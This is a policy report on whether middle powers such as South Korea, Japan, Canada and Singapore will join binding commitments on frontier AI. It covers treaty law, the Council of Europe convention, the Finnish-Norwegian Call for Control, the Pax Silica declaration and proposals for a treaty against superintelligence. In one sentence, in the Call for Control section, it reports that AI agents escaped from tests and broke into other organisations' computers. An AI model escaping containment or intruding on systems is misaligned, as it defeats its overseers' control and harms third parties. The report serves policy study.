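# Whether middle powers will join binding international commitments on frontier AI

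## What it means for a middle power to be bound on frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the few general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. Developers in the United States and China build most of them. Other governments feel the effects of these models but can neither license nor tax their makers, and some have begun to write international rules. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway began in September 2026, is a leaders' statement without legal force. Whether countries such as South Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore will take on firmer duties than a statement is a question whose answer depends partly on the definitions of "middle power" and "binding". Both terms have several meanings in use, so a forecast that is right under one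 definition can be wrong under another.

### Which states count as middle powers

Canadian officials put forward the term "middle power" during the negotiations that created the United Nations, to claim a place for states that were neither great powers nor powerless. Scholars have argued about its meaning ever since. *Is anyone a middle power?* (Robertson and Carr, 2023) traces the main attempts to define it.

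One way to identify middle powers is to rank states by material strength. Canada and Australia usually come between 8th and 15th in lists of economic size or military capacity, well above the middle of the world's 195 states. Scholars who rank states this way also tend to leave out Russia, Brazil and Iran, whose economies ranked 11th, 12th and 18th in 2022. A more popular approach, which dates from 1993, defines a middle power by its diplomatic conduct, as a state that works through multilateral institutions and behaves as a good international citizen. A looser approach accepts a state's own description of itself. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*, critics object that a label any government can claim may be worth very little.

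Robertson and Carr looked at six states that call themselves middle powers, including Canada and South Korea, and concluded that the concept no longer helps interpret what these states do and should be retired. For the study of treaties, the conduct-based definition is also circular. If a middle power is by definition a state that supports multilateral rules, then the definition already assumes that middle powers will join them.

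Writers on AI mostly avoid the problem by defining middle powers according to their position in the AI economy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a jurisdiction as an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has a market, a regional influence or a body of rules that gives it some leverage over how others deploy the models. It uses this definition instead of an earlier one, "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China, because the earlier one excludes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding duties on AI providers. A jurisdiction can also matter as a supplier, and Taiwan, with its semiconductor industry, is the obvious case. A middle power in this sense is a state, or the European Union, that hosts no developer at the AI frontier but matters as a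 market, a supplier or a rule-maker.

France and Canada are borderline cases under the definition because each has a company, Mistral AI and Cohere respectively, that trains and releases general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to outside estimates of training compute, neither company had passed that threshold by 30 July 2026, so both countries stay in the group.

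The 10^26-operation threshold is usable, but it will become less informative as training runs grow. A French or Canadian model could pass it and still trail the best American and Chinese models by a wide margin. The threshold also differs from the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A company can therefore fall under the Act's heavier duties while its home state remains a middle power.

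### From pledge to treaty

Lawyers distinguish treaties from other agreements by asking what the states intended. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents a drafting committee's draft conclusions on this point to the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not determine whether an agreement is binding. A clause denying the agreement legal force is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants meant, but other clauses can contradict it, and the committee wants each agreement assessed case by case. The conclusions are provisional, and the Commission has not yet settled which signs of intention count when the text does not indicate whether it is binding.

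A yes-or-no test of this kind leaves out much of what matters to a government. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, replace it with three properties, each a matter of degree and each able to vary without the others:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule binds the state in law.
- **Precision** is the extent to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, what the state must or must not do.
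- **Delegation** is the extent to which third parties, such as a court or a secretariat, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules.

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly general, and precise rules came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Binding law can also require very little, as in the International Monetary Fund's articles, which require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

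Diplomats often describe an arrangement that falls between a leaders' statement and a treaty as "politically binding." Here, a semi-binding commitment means something stricter: a pledge without treaty force that still carries a specific duty and some review, reciprocity or consequence for breach. A bare promise to cooperate does not qualify, however formally it is made.

Suppose a group of governments wants its members to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours. The wording below is invented.

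| | Leaders' pledge | Semi-binding arrangement | Treaty article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | We will aim to share information on serious AI incidents promptly, where possible within 72 hours. | Each participant will notify the others within 72 hours of learning of a serious AI incident, as the annex defines it. The secretariat will publish a yearly list of late notices. A participant that misses two deadlines will receive no notices until it has filed its own. This text creates no obligations under international law. | Each Party shall notify the Secretariat within 72 hours of learning of a serious AI incident, as Annex A defines it. Any Party may take a dispute over this article to binding arbitration. |
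| Obligation | None in law | None in law | High |
| Precision | Low: "aim", "where possible", no definition | High | High |
| Delegation | None | Modest: a secretariat records and publishes | High: arbitrators decide |

Most of the drafting work is making the terms precise, and this work is the same for the arrangement and the treaty. Drafters have to define a "serious" incident. Schwab and colleagues use the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. It excludes near misses. Drafters also have to decide when the deadline starts to run. If it runs from the incident itself, a government may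 be in breach before it has heard of the event. But a government could delay the deadline indefinitely by not looking into incidents if the deadline only starts once it learns of them.

The treaty version adds legal consequences. A party that fails to report owes reparation to any state it has injured, cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, and remains bound when a new cabinet with other preferences takes office. Much of this weakens without the arbitration clause. As Abbott and colleagues explain, only an injured state may complain of a breach, and it is hard to say which state a late incident report injures. A treaty without arbitration might influence a government less than the semi-binding arrangement, under which a government that reports late loses something it wants. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal form alone changes behaviour much where delegation is weak, but they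 observe that states frame their agreements with great care, which suggests that states believe it does.

If the drafter of a semi-binding arrangement borrows the arbitration clause to strengthen enforcement, the text will disclaim legal force while also providing a way to settle disputes. This is the kind of contradiction that Fife's committee had in mind, and a court might find that the participants had made a treaty after all.

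### How a state joins a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, sets out the general rules. States first negotiate and adopt a text, but adopting it does not bind them. Adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

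The next step is signature, which under a few treaties is enough to express consent to be bound. Most large treaties require a further act, and for these, signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the body or government that keeps it. The interval between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. Newspapers often say that a parliament has "ratified" a treaty when it has voted to approve it, but the vote does not bind the state internationally until the government deposits that document, so ratifications are best counted by deposits.

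Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 requires little else. In the invented example, such a state would not have to report incidents within 72 hours, but the other signatories could fairly object if it passed a law forbidding AI companies to tell foreign governments about incidents.

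A state that did not sign a treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification but is open only where the treaty allows it or all the parties agree. South Korea was not among the non-European states that helped draft the Framework Convention. According to a note by the Council of Europe (2025), a state in that position would by custom write to ask for an invitation, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Canada and Japan took part in the drafting, so they do not need to ask. Once invited, a state has five years to accede. The treaty would bind it from the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if it deposited its instrument on 10 March, it would be bound from 1 July.

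States can also join with conditions. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision as it applies to that state. The treaty may forbid reservations, and a state may never make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A declaration usually explains how the state interprets a provision without changing its legal effect, but under the Vienna Convention a statement that does change the legal effect is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. A country could therefore be a party to an incident-reporting treaty but have excluded incidents in its armed forces or its largest company.

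Finally, the treaty has to enter into force under its own terms, which commonly require a set number of ratifications. A state that ratifies early may wait years before it has any duty to perform. A treaty creates no obligations for states outside it without their consent. Joining is seldom permanent, since many treaties let a party leave after a period of notice, and most arms control agreements allow withdrawal when a party judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

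### What a middle power might have to do

The legal form of a commitment determines how firmly a state is bound. The burden on the state depends on what it has promised to do, and the possible duties for middle powers vary a good deal.

A limit on training runs would restrict the size or capability of models that anyone on the state's territory may build. A limit set at the frontier would not constrain most middle powers today, because nobody there trains at that scale, but they would give up the chance to try later. France and Canada would give up more because they have companies closer to the frontier.

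Controls on chips fall on the countries that make them, while controls on data centres fall on the countries that host them. Taiwan might have to refuse export licences, for example, and the United Arab Emirates might have to admit inspectors. Chatham House describes the Emirates as having traded hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and large investments in infrastructure, so they would stand to lose a lot from a duty that unsettled this arrangement.

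Market-access conditions use the state's leverage as a buyer. A government lets a company sell its model only if the company meets certain safety requirements. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether such requirements affect the models sold in other markets. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere, unchanged, and supply more paperwork in the strict market. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much, so developers would follow the strict rule everywhere.

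Evaluation duties concern tests of what a model can do, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make it misbehave. The duty may fall on the state, which then funds a testing body and shares its results, or on the developer, which must submit its model. A middle power can promise to do its own share of testing, but much less confidently that a company in California or Hangzhou will hand over a model before release.

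Incident reporting has a milder form of the same weakness, though it looks like the easiest duty to meet. A government can report only what it has learned, and the developer abroad often knows first. A middle power would probably need a domestic law requiring companies that operate in its market to report incidents to it before it could sign the 72-hour article in good faith.

### Four views of the way forward

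People who work on the question disagree about which of these duties should come first and who should act. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers should act together to deter and prevent AI far beyond human ability, because otherwise each may have to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, the first members of its governing council, who could later admit other states with leverage over AI. Those who put access first think a middle power should secure good models and some capability of its own before it accepts limits. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, adds that such states can do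 useful work on how people deploy AI but cannot bind Washington on how companies develop it. Gradualists expect shared practice to turn voluntary rules into something that works like regulation. A related camp thinks serious coordination will become possible only after an AI crisis has crossed borders.

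## What middle powers have signed so far

By mid-November 2026, middle powers had signed many international texts on AI. The main ones are the statements from four AI summits, the Framework Convention, the Call for Control and the US-led Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains. Only the Framework Convention is a treaty, and it is not about frontier models.

### The summit statements

Governments met for AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Participants issued a non-binding joint statement each time. Frontier AI was the main subject at Bletchley, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that governments should cooperate on the risks.

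The Paris declaration covered a broader subject. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries backed its call for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, with China, France, India and the EU among the signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, even though the declaration had no legal force and a government could endorse it without changing a law or a budget. The UK had signed the Framework Convention, a treaty, only five months earlier, so knowing how little a text requires is not enough to predict who will sign it.

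### The Framework Convention

Each party to the Framework Convention must make sure that the way people develop and use AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must adopt measures that give effect to principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy. It must also offer remedies to people whose rights are violated through the use of AI systems, and keep assessing and reducing the risks. Parties report on what they have done to a conference of the parties. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention is high in obligation but low in precision, because each party largely picks its own measures.

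The Council of Europe (2025) describes the Framework Convention as technology-neutral, a choice meant to keep it from going out of date. The treaty therefore contains no threshold of computing power or capability, and the same general duties cover a program that sorts welfare claims and the most capable model in the world. It sets no limit on training runs, gives no one a right to inspect a data centre, and creates no channel through which one government must warn another of a serious incident. A party could probably comply without requiring an outside evaluation of a frontier model. A state's decision to join is therefore at best indirect evidence about whether it would join a treaty specific to frontier AI.

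Parties can also choose how to treat private companies. The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, a party may either apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's object and purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Three signatories had filed declarations on how they would apply the treaty to private companies by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway undertook to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. The EU did too, but through its AI Act, so ratification gave companies in Europe few new rules. Ukraine chose other measures instead. Japan, Canada and the UK had not yet filed declarations. Because nearly all frontier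 developers are private companies, most of what the treaty could change about frontier AI in these three countries remains undecided.

The exemptions narrow the treaty further. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments therefore have little reason to stay out for fear of restricting their armies or intelligence services. But the treaty does least about military uses and work before release, which account for much of the concern about frontier AI.

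The treaty was not yet in force in October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. Five signatories must ratify before the treaty enters into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, among them the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none of them ratified in the two years after the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Even if the four missing ratifications had all been deposited on 23 October 2026, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027.

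This delay keeps out states that took no part in the drafting, because the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers can invite them to accede only after the treaty has entered into force. South Korea, Singapore, India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa could not have joined in 2026 even if their governments had wanted to. According to the Council of Europe's note on accession, the secretariat first consults all the member states about a request, including those that have not joined the treaty. A group of national representatives then examines the request, and the Committee of Ministers votes. Every existing party has to agree, so an early applicant might find it easier to join than a late one, because fewer parties would hold a veto.

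A state from outside the Council of Europe that joins must help pay for the treaty's monitoring. It can make reservations or declarations only when it deposits its instrument of accession. Australia, like Canada and Japan, helped draft the treaty and can sign without an invitation, but it had not signed by October 2026.

### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, after a summer when AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The full text is short and makes three demands (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

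1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
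3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Oddly, the leaders address the demand for mandatory testing to companies. A company can test its own models, but only a legislature can make testing mandatory for its competitors, and the signatories did not promise to pass such a law. The demand for an institution is the most ambitious of the three, because an institution with powers of verification would involve far more delegation than the Framework Convention does. However, the demand is only to explore the idea, so a government could meet it by holding a few meetings and then dropping the idea.

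According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call does not establish a UN agency, technical thresholds or compulsory testing. Governments would have to negotiate all three. The Call is not even semi-binding, because leaders who endorse it take on no specific duty and face no review.

The first list had 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish president's official announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The numbers differ because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. About half of the countries are in northern and western Europe, including Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Denmark and Ireland. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab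 Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for the last three.

South Korea, Japan, the UK, France, India and Brazil were missing from it, as were the United States and China. Their absence is weak evidence of opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that British prime minister Andy Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

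Nine more countries joined the list shortly after the launch, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, published on 30 October. Press reports on 24 September listed France and Austria as endorsers. If none of the nine had already been counted, the official starting count of 20 had grown to 29 by late October. The total would be 30 using the starting count of 21 that some newspapers reported.

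On 28 October Stubb and Støre met virtually with other leaders to discuss next steps. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore wrote afterwards that the leaders had talked about practical cooperation, including reporting AI incidents. He suggested that interested countries start by piloting secure ways to share these reports. Wong wants the reports to include near misses that caused no harm, as they do in aviation. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident would be too narrow for this.

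A pilot with firm deadlines and consequences, which was still only a suggestion at the end of October, could become the first semi-binding product of the Call.

### The Pax Silica declaration

The US State Department launched the Pax Silica initiative in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is a general statement of "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. South Korea, Japan, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the UK signed it at a meeting in Washington, while the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*. India signed in February 2026.

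By June, Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. That month, 35 economies signed a separate statement on an AI "opportunity partnership". Bean notes that critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and have faulted it for excluding Canada and Mexico.

The Pax Silica declaration, formally the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is later and more specific. The United States signed it on 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text and the State Department's accompanying note.

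The declaration uses "super intelligence" throughout to mean AI in general, not AI far beyond human ability. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that President Trump had signed an executive order renaming the technology. According to a footnote in the declaration, some participants still call it artificial intelligence.

Most of the declaration defines what the participants want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, transport and communications networks, energy systems and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend. The participants affirm that safeguarding both is "a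 shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups.

The State Department proposed five groups:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- the adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration is almost certainly not legally binding. It has no clause on ratification, entry into force or dispute settlement. Its signatories are "participants" who declare a "common understanding", whereas a treaty would usually use "shall" to set out the parties' duties. No sentence expressly denies the declaration legal force, but nothing else in the text suggests an intention to create legal duties.

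The declaration also falls short of a semi-binding commitment. No participant promised to control a particular export or screen a particular kind of investment, and no one will review what each of them does. The working groups could change this if they agree on lists of goods and common rules. Newspapers called the declaration a pact, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* reported that the signatories had pledged to safeguard sensitive technologies. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the text by whether partners' access to chips, critical minerals and energy infrastructure changes in practice.

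Even a much firmer declaration would do little to restrain frontier AI development. The participants want to keep the technology away from hostile outsiders and build more of it among themselves. The declaration contains nothing on testing models before release, limiting training runs or reporting incidents. The group on security and resilience may take up some of these subjects, but its name alone doesn't show that it will.

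### Who had joined what

The table covers twelve middle powers and the three texts other than the summit statements. Each column has its own date. A "yes" for the Call or the Pax Silica declaration means that a leader, minister or other representative endorsed a non-binding text.

| | Framework Convention (23 October 2026) | Call for Control, first list (21 September 2026) | Pax Silica declaration (15 November 2026) |
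|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | Signed 11 February 2025, not ratified | No | Yes |
| Canada | Signed 11 February 2025, not ratified | Yes | No |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK | Signed 5 September 2024, not ratified | No | Yes |
| France | Only through the EU | No (listed in press reports by 24 September) | No |
| Germany | Only through the EU | Yes | No (expected to sign within days) |
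| Singapore | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | No |

Six of the twelve were on the Call's first list, and seven signed the Pax Silica declaration. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did both, and they are the only countries on both complete lists. The United States, Israel and Qatar also signed Pax Silica but were not among the Call's first 20 countries. The overlap may have grown. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who convened the Pax Silica meeting, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign in the same week, and adding Germany and the Netherlands would raise the overlap to five countries. Some of the nine countries that joined the Call late could also add to it.

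Three of these twelve governments asked for international oversight of frontier models in September and joined an American supply-chain coalition in November. That overlap is about what chance would produce, since drawing six names and then seven at random from the twelve would put three or four in both draws on average. The sample is tiny and not random, but it gives no sign that the two texts divide middle powers into rival camps.

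A "no" in the table can mean different things. Six of the twelve states cannot yet join the Framework Convention. Of the six that can, Japan, Canada and the UK have signed, and France and Germany are covered by the EU's ratification for matters within its powers. Only Australia has stayed out. Canada was outside the Pax Silica initiative, so its absence from the declaration is weak evidence of its preferences. Germany was already a member in June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so it may have missed signing the declaration by only days. The Call was open to the leader of any country, so a "no" there comes closest to a choice, although some governments may have needed more time than the launch allowed.

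With these allowances, most of the twelve have endorsed general statements but accepted little legal obligation. Ten had endorsed the Call or the Pax Silica declaration, according to the lists in the table, and France appears to have joined the Call within days. Brazil had joined neither, but it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. No state had ratified the Framework Convention in its own name. Because that treaty was not in force, the most that any of the twelve owed under these texts was a duty not to defeat the Convention's object and purpose before it takes effect.

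## The case for a treaty among middle powers before the United States and China join

No text that middle powers have endorsed so far would stop a company from training a more dangerous model. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposes that these countries sign a binding treaty against developing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would punish countries that kept working on ASI, and they would start without waiting for the United States or China.

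### The Vassal's Wager

The argument starts from how weak middle powers are individually. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR). In 2024 they released a combined 73 cutting-edge AI models, while the rest of the world released 13.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, explains why the gap might become permanent. If AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Eventually the lead brings overwhelming military power. A superpower that expects to lose the race therefore has a reason to attack while it still can. Middle powers can't compete, and none can reliably force a superpower to stop. Some of them, such as the UK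 and France, have nuclear weapons, but according to the paper, nuclear threats would be a very unreliable deterrent because the red lines would be vague and the punishment all-or-nothing.

A middle power may then fall back on what the team calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping for the best. The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rivals, and then chooses to respect the sovereignty of an ally that could not force it to. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time.

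Two of the four risks are not specific to the wager, since a war between superpowers or an AI beyond human control would also harm a neutral country. A treaty is better than the wager only if it makes those outcomes less likely, and a country whose treaty fails may have to ask an annoyed patron for protection. Amadori, who co-wrote the earlier paper, replies in *The Three Filters* that ASI would give its creator an insurmountable advantage if the creator survived, so everyone in the race is tempted to cut corners. He thinks plans without international coordination fail because they leave that temptation in place.

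The case for an emergency treaty also depends heavily on whether AI automates AI research. If progress levels off first, the team finds the future harder to predict, and such a treaty becomes harder to justify. Middle powers would still have problems, since foreign companies might automate large parts of their economies and weaken their diplomatic position.

### How the proposed agreement would work

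Members would first ban work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) at home. The proposal relies on a separate verification system, and its proponents cite Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* as an example. Article I of that draft shows how broad the ban could be. Each party would prohibit developing ASI on its territory, along with activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows which step would be the last before ASI. Some less advanced work could continue under international supervision. Only parties could do this work or own the chips and factories that might lead to ASI if unsupervised.

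Members would then apply comprehensive export controls to AI hardware and software sold to non-members, and limit imports of AI services from them. The proponents cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents. Both treaties affect a much narrower range of trade than limits on AI services would, because many offices now use these services every day.

The penalties would increase as a country outside the verification system pursued more dangerous research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether. The treaty would set the red lines and the penalty for crossing each one in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. All members would act together, so any retaliation against them would be spread among them.

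As a last resort, members would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force in self-defence before it succeeded. Proponents argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons, where the threat of mutual destruction can restrain both sides, because the first country to automate AI research might win everything. The self-defence claim is legally the weakest part of the proposal. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the United States, as a non-party to the treaty, would not have to accept that a training run in Texas was an armed attack.

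The proponents recommend that the treaty, including all of these measures, take effect only once its signatories have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. This is a sensible answer to the fear of going first, because early signatories could show that they were willing without bearing the burden of an embargo too small to work.

The population threshold would be harder to reach than the economic one. The EU has roughly 18% of world GDP at market exchange rates but only 5–6% of the world's people. India has about 18% of the people and nearly 4% of GDP, so the two together would pass both thresholds. Without India, the EU, Japan, the UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia would have about 30% of world GDP but less than 10% of the population. Even adding Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil would leave them slightly short of the population threshold. The treaty can take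 effect without a superpower, as its proponents say, but it would probably need India.

Each new member is then supposed to make others more likely to join the coalition, because it enlarges the protected market and makes exclusion more expensive. Eventually the United States and China would each see that joining could severely undermine the other, and neither would want to be the last one outside. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. It models the race between superpowers as a game and finds that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. A coalition would still have to show that its penalties could create those conditions.

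### The market-access version

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose a milder form of collective pressure, without embargoes or the threat of force. In a Project Syndicate commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they call on middle powers to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety requirements, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits.

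LaForge and Orr also want governments to pool money for AI safety research institutes, share testing facilities and set up common systems for monitoring and reporting incidents. Shared institutes could save money and also make their members useful to the great powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, middle powers with enough technical skill can act as trusted certifiers. If that is right, good testers would give members some influence even over states that ignored their market rules.

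LaForge and Orr want a coordinated agenda and clear red lines ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Signatories of the Call for Control have already endorsed much of the proposal's content, but they have not promised to keep a model off the market if its developer refuses to have it tested.

Middle powers could begin parts of this without a treaty. In autumn 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. Governments could each pass a law that meets a common standard and later turn that standard into a treaty.

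### How much leverage members would have

Companies will accept conditions on selling in a market if leaving would cost them more than complying. For example, suppose a hypothetical company has revenue of $60 billion a year, half of it profit. Audits cost it $100 million a year. Testing also delays new models, and because the company sells the same model everywhere, the delay costs it 5% of its worldwide revenue, or $3 billion. Complying therefore costs $3.1 billion. If the coalition's members provide 25% of its revenue, leaving would cost it $7.5 billion in profit, so it stays.

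The break-even share in this example is about 10% of the company's revenue. A single country with 3% would lose the model if it insisted on the tests, but a group of countries with a combined share above 10% could get the tests and keep the model. An AI policy adviser made a similar point about Canada in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacks bargaining power and would need a coalition to get it.

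If delay cost the company 15% of its revenue instead of 5%, the break-even share would rise to about 30%. Losses of that size are most plausible when a strong competitor escapes the rule, for example a Chinese developer that sells little in member countries. Members would need each company's sales by country to know whether their share was large enough. That share would differ between a company with consumers worldwide and one that mainly serves American businesses and agencies.

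Some middle powers have supply-chain leverage that doesn't depend on sales. Chatham House notes that ASML, a company in the Netherlands, is the world leader in photolithography. Chipmakers need its machines to print circuits. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into AI chips. An embargo on memory could stop the production of new AI chips within months, once stocks ran out. An embargo on lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, since existing factories could keep running. Neither embargo would shut down data centres already in operation.

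*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes, but predicts that the superpowers will develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". An embargo would presumably speed up that work. The research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers keep building factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which become more useful as AI improves. That might slow the coalition's loss of leverage, but the coalition could not easily replace what it used up.

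The proponents want an early start because, they warn, a superpower that believes ASI is within reach may accept very large temporary losses for a chance at total victory. But governments are most likely to agree to such a demanding treaty when the danger already looks close. This timing problem is at least as serious as any lack of leverage.

Talent gives members less to bargain with. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) notes that the United States and China already have a large share of the world's top AI researchers. Researchers can also move abroad much more easily than chip factories can, and a strict ban at home might even send more researchers to California.

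### If companies leave, Washington retaliates or members disagree

A company could stay in the members' markets but offer an older model there instead of its best one. Supporters of market conditions reply that the combined market is too valuable for companies to do this. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, opposes the strategy but accepts that entry conditions in a vital market can change how developers build their models. He doubts such conditions would last. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US administration for help.

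The events of June 2026 give proponents a better reply. Anthropic had just extended its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A government that avoids regulation to keep its access may therefore lose it anyway. But a government that has just lost access may conclude that it should do nothing to annoy Washington.

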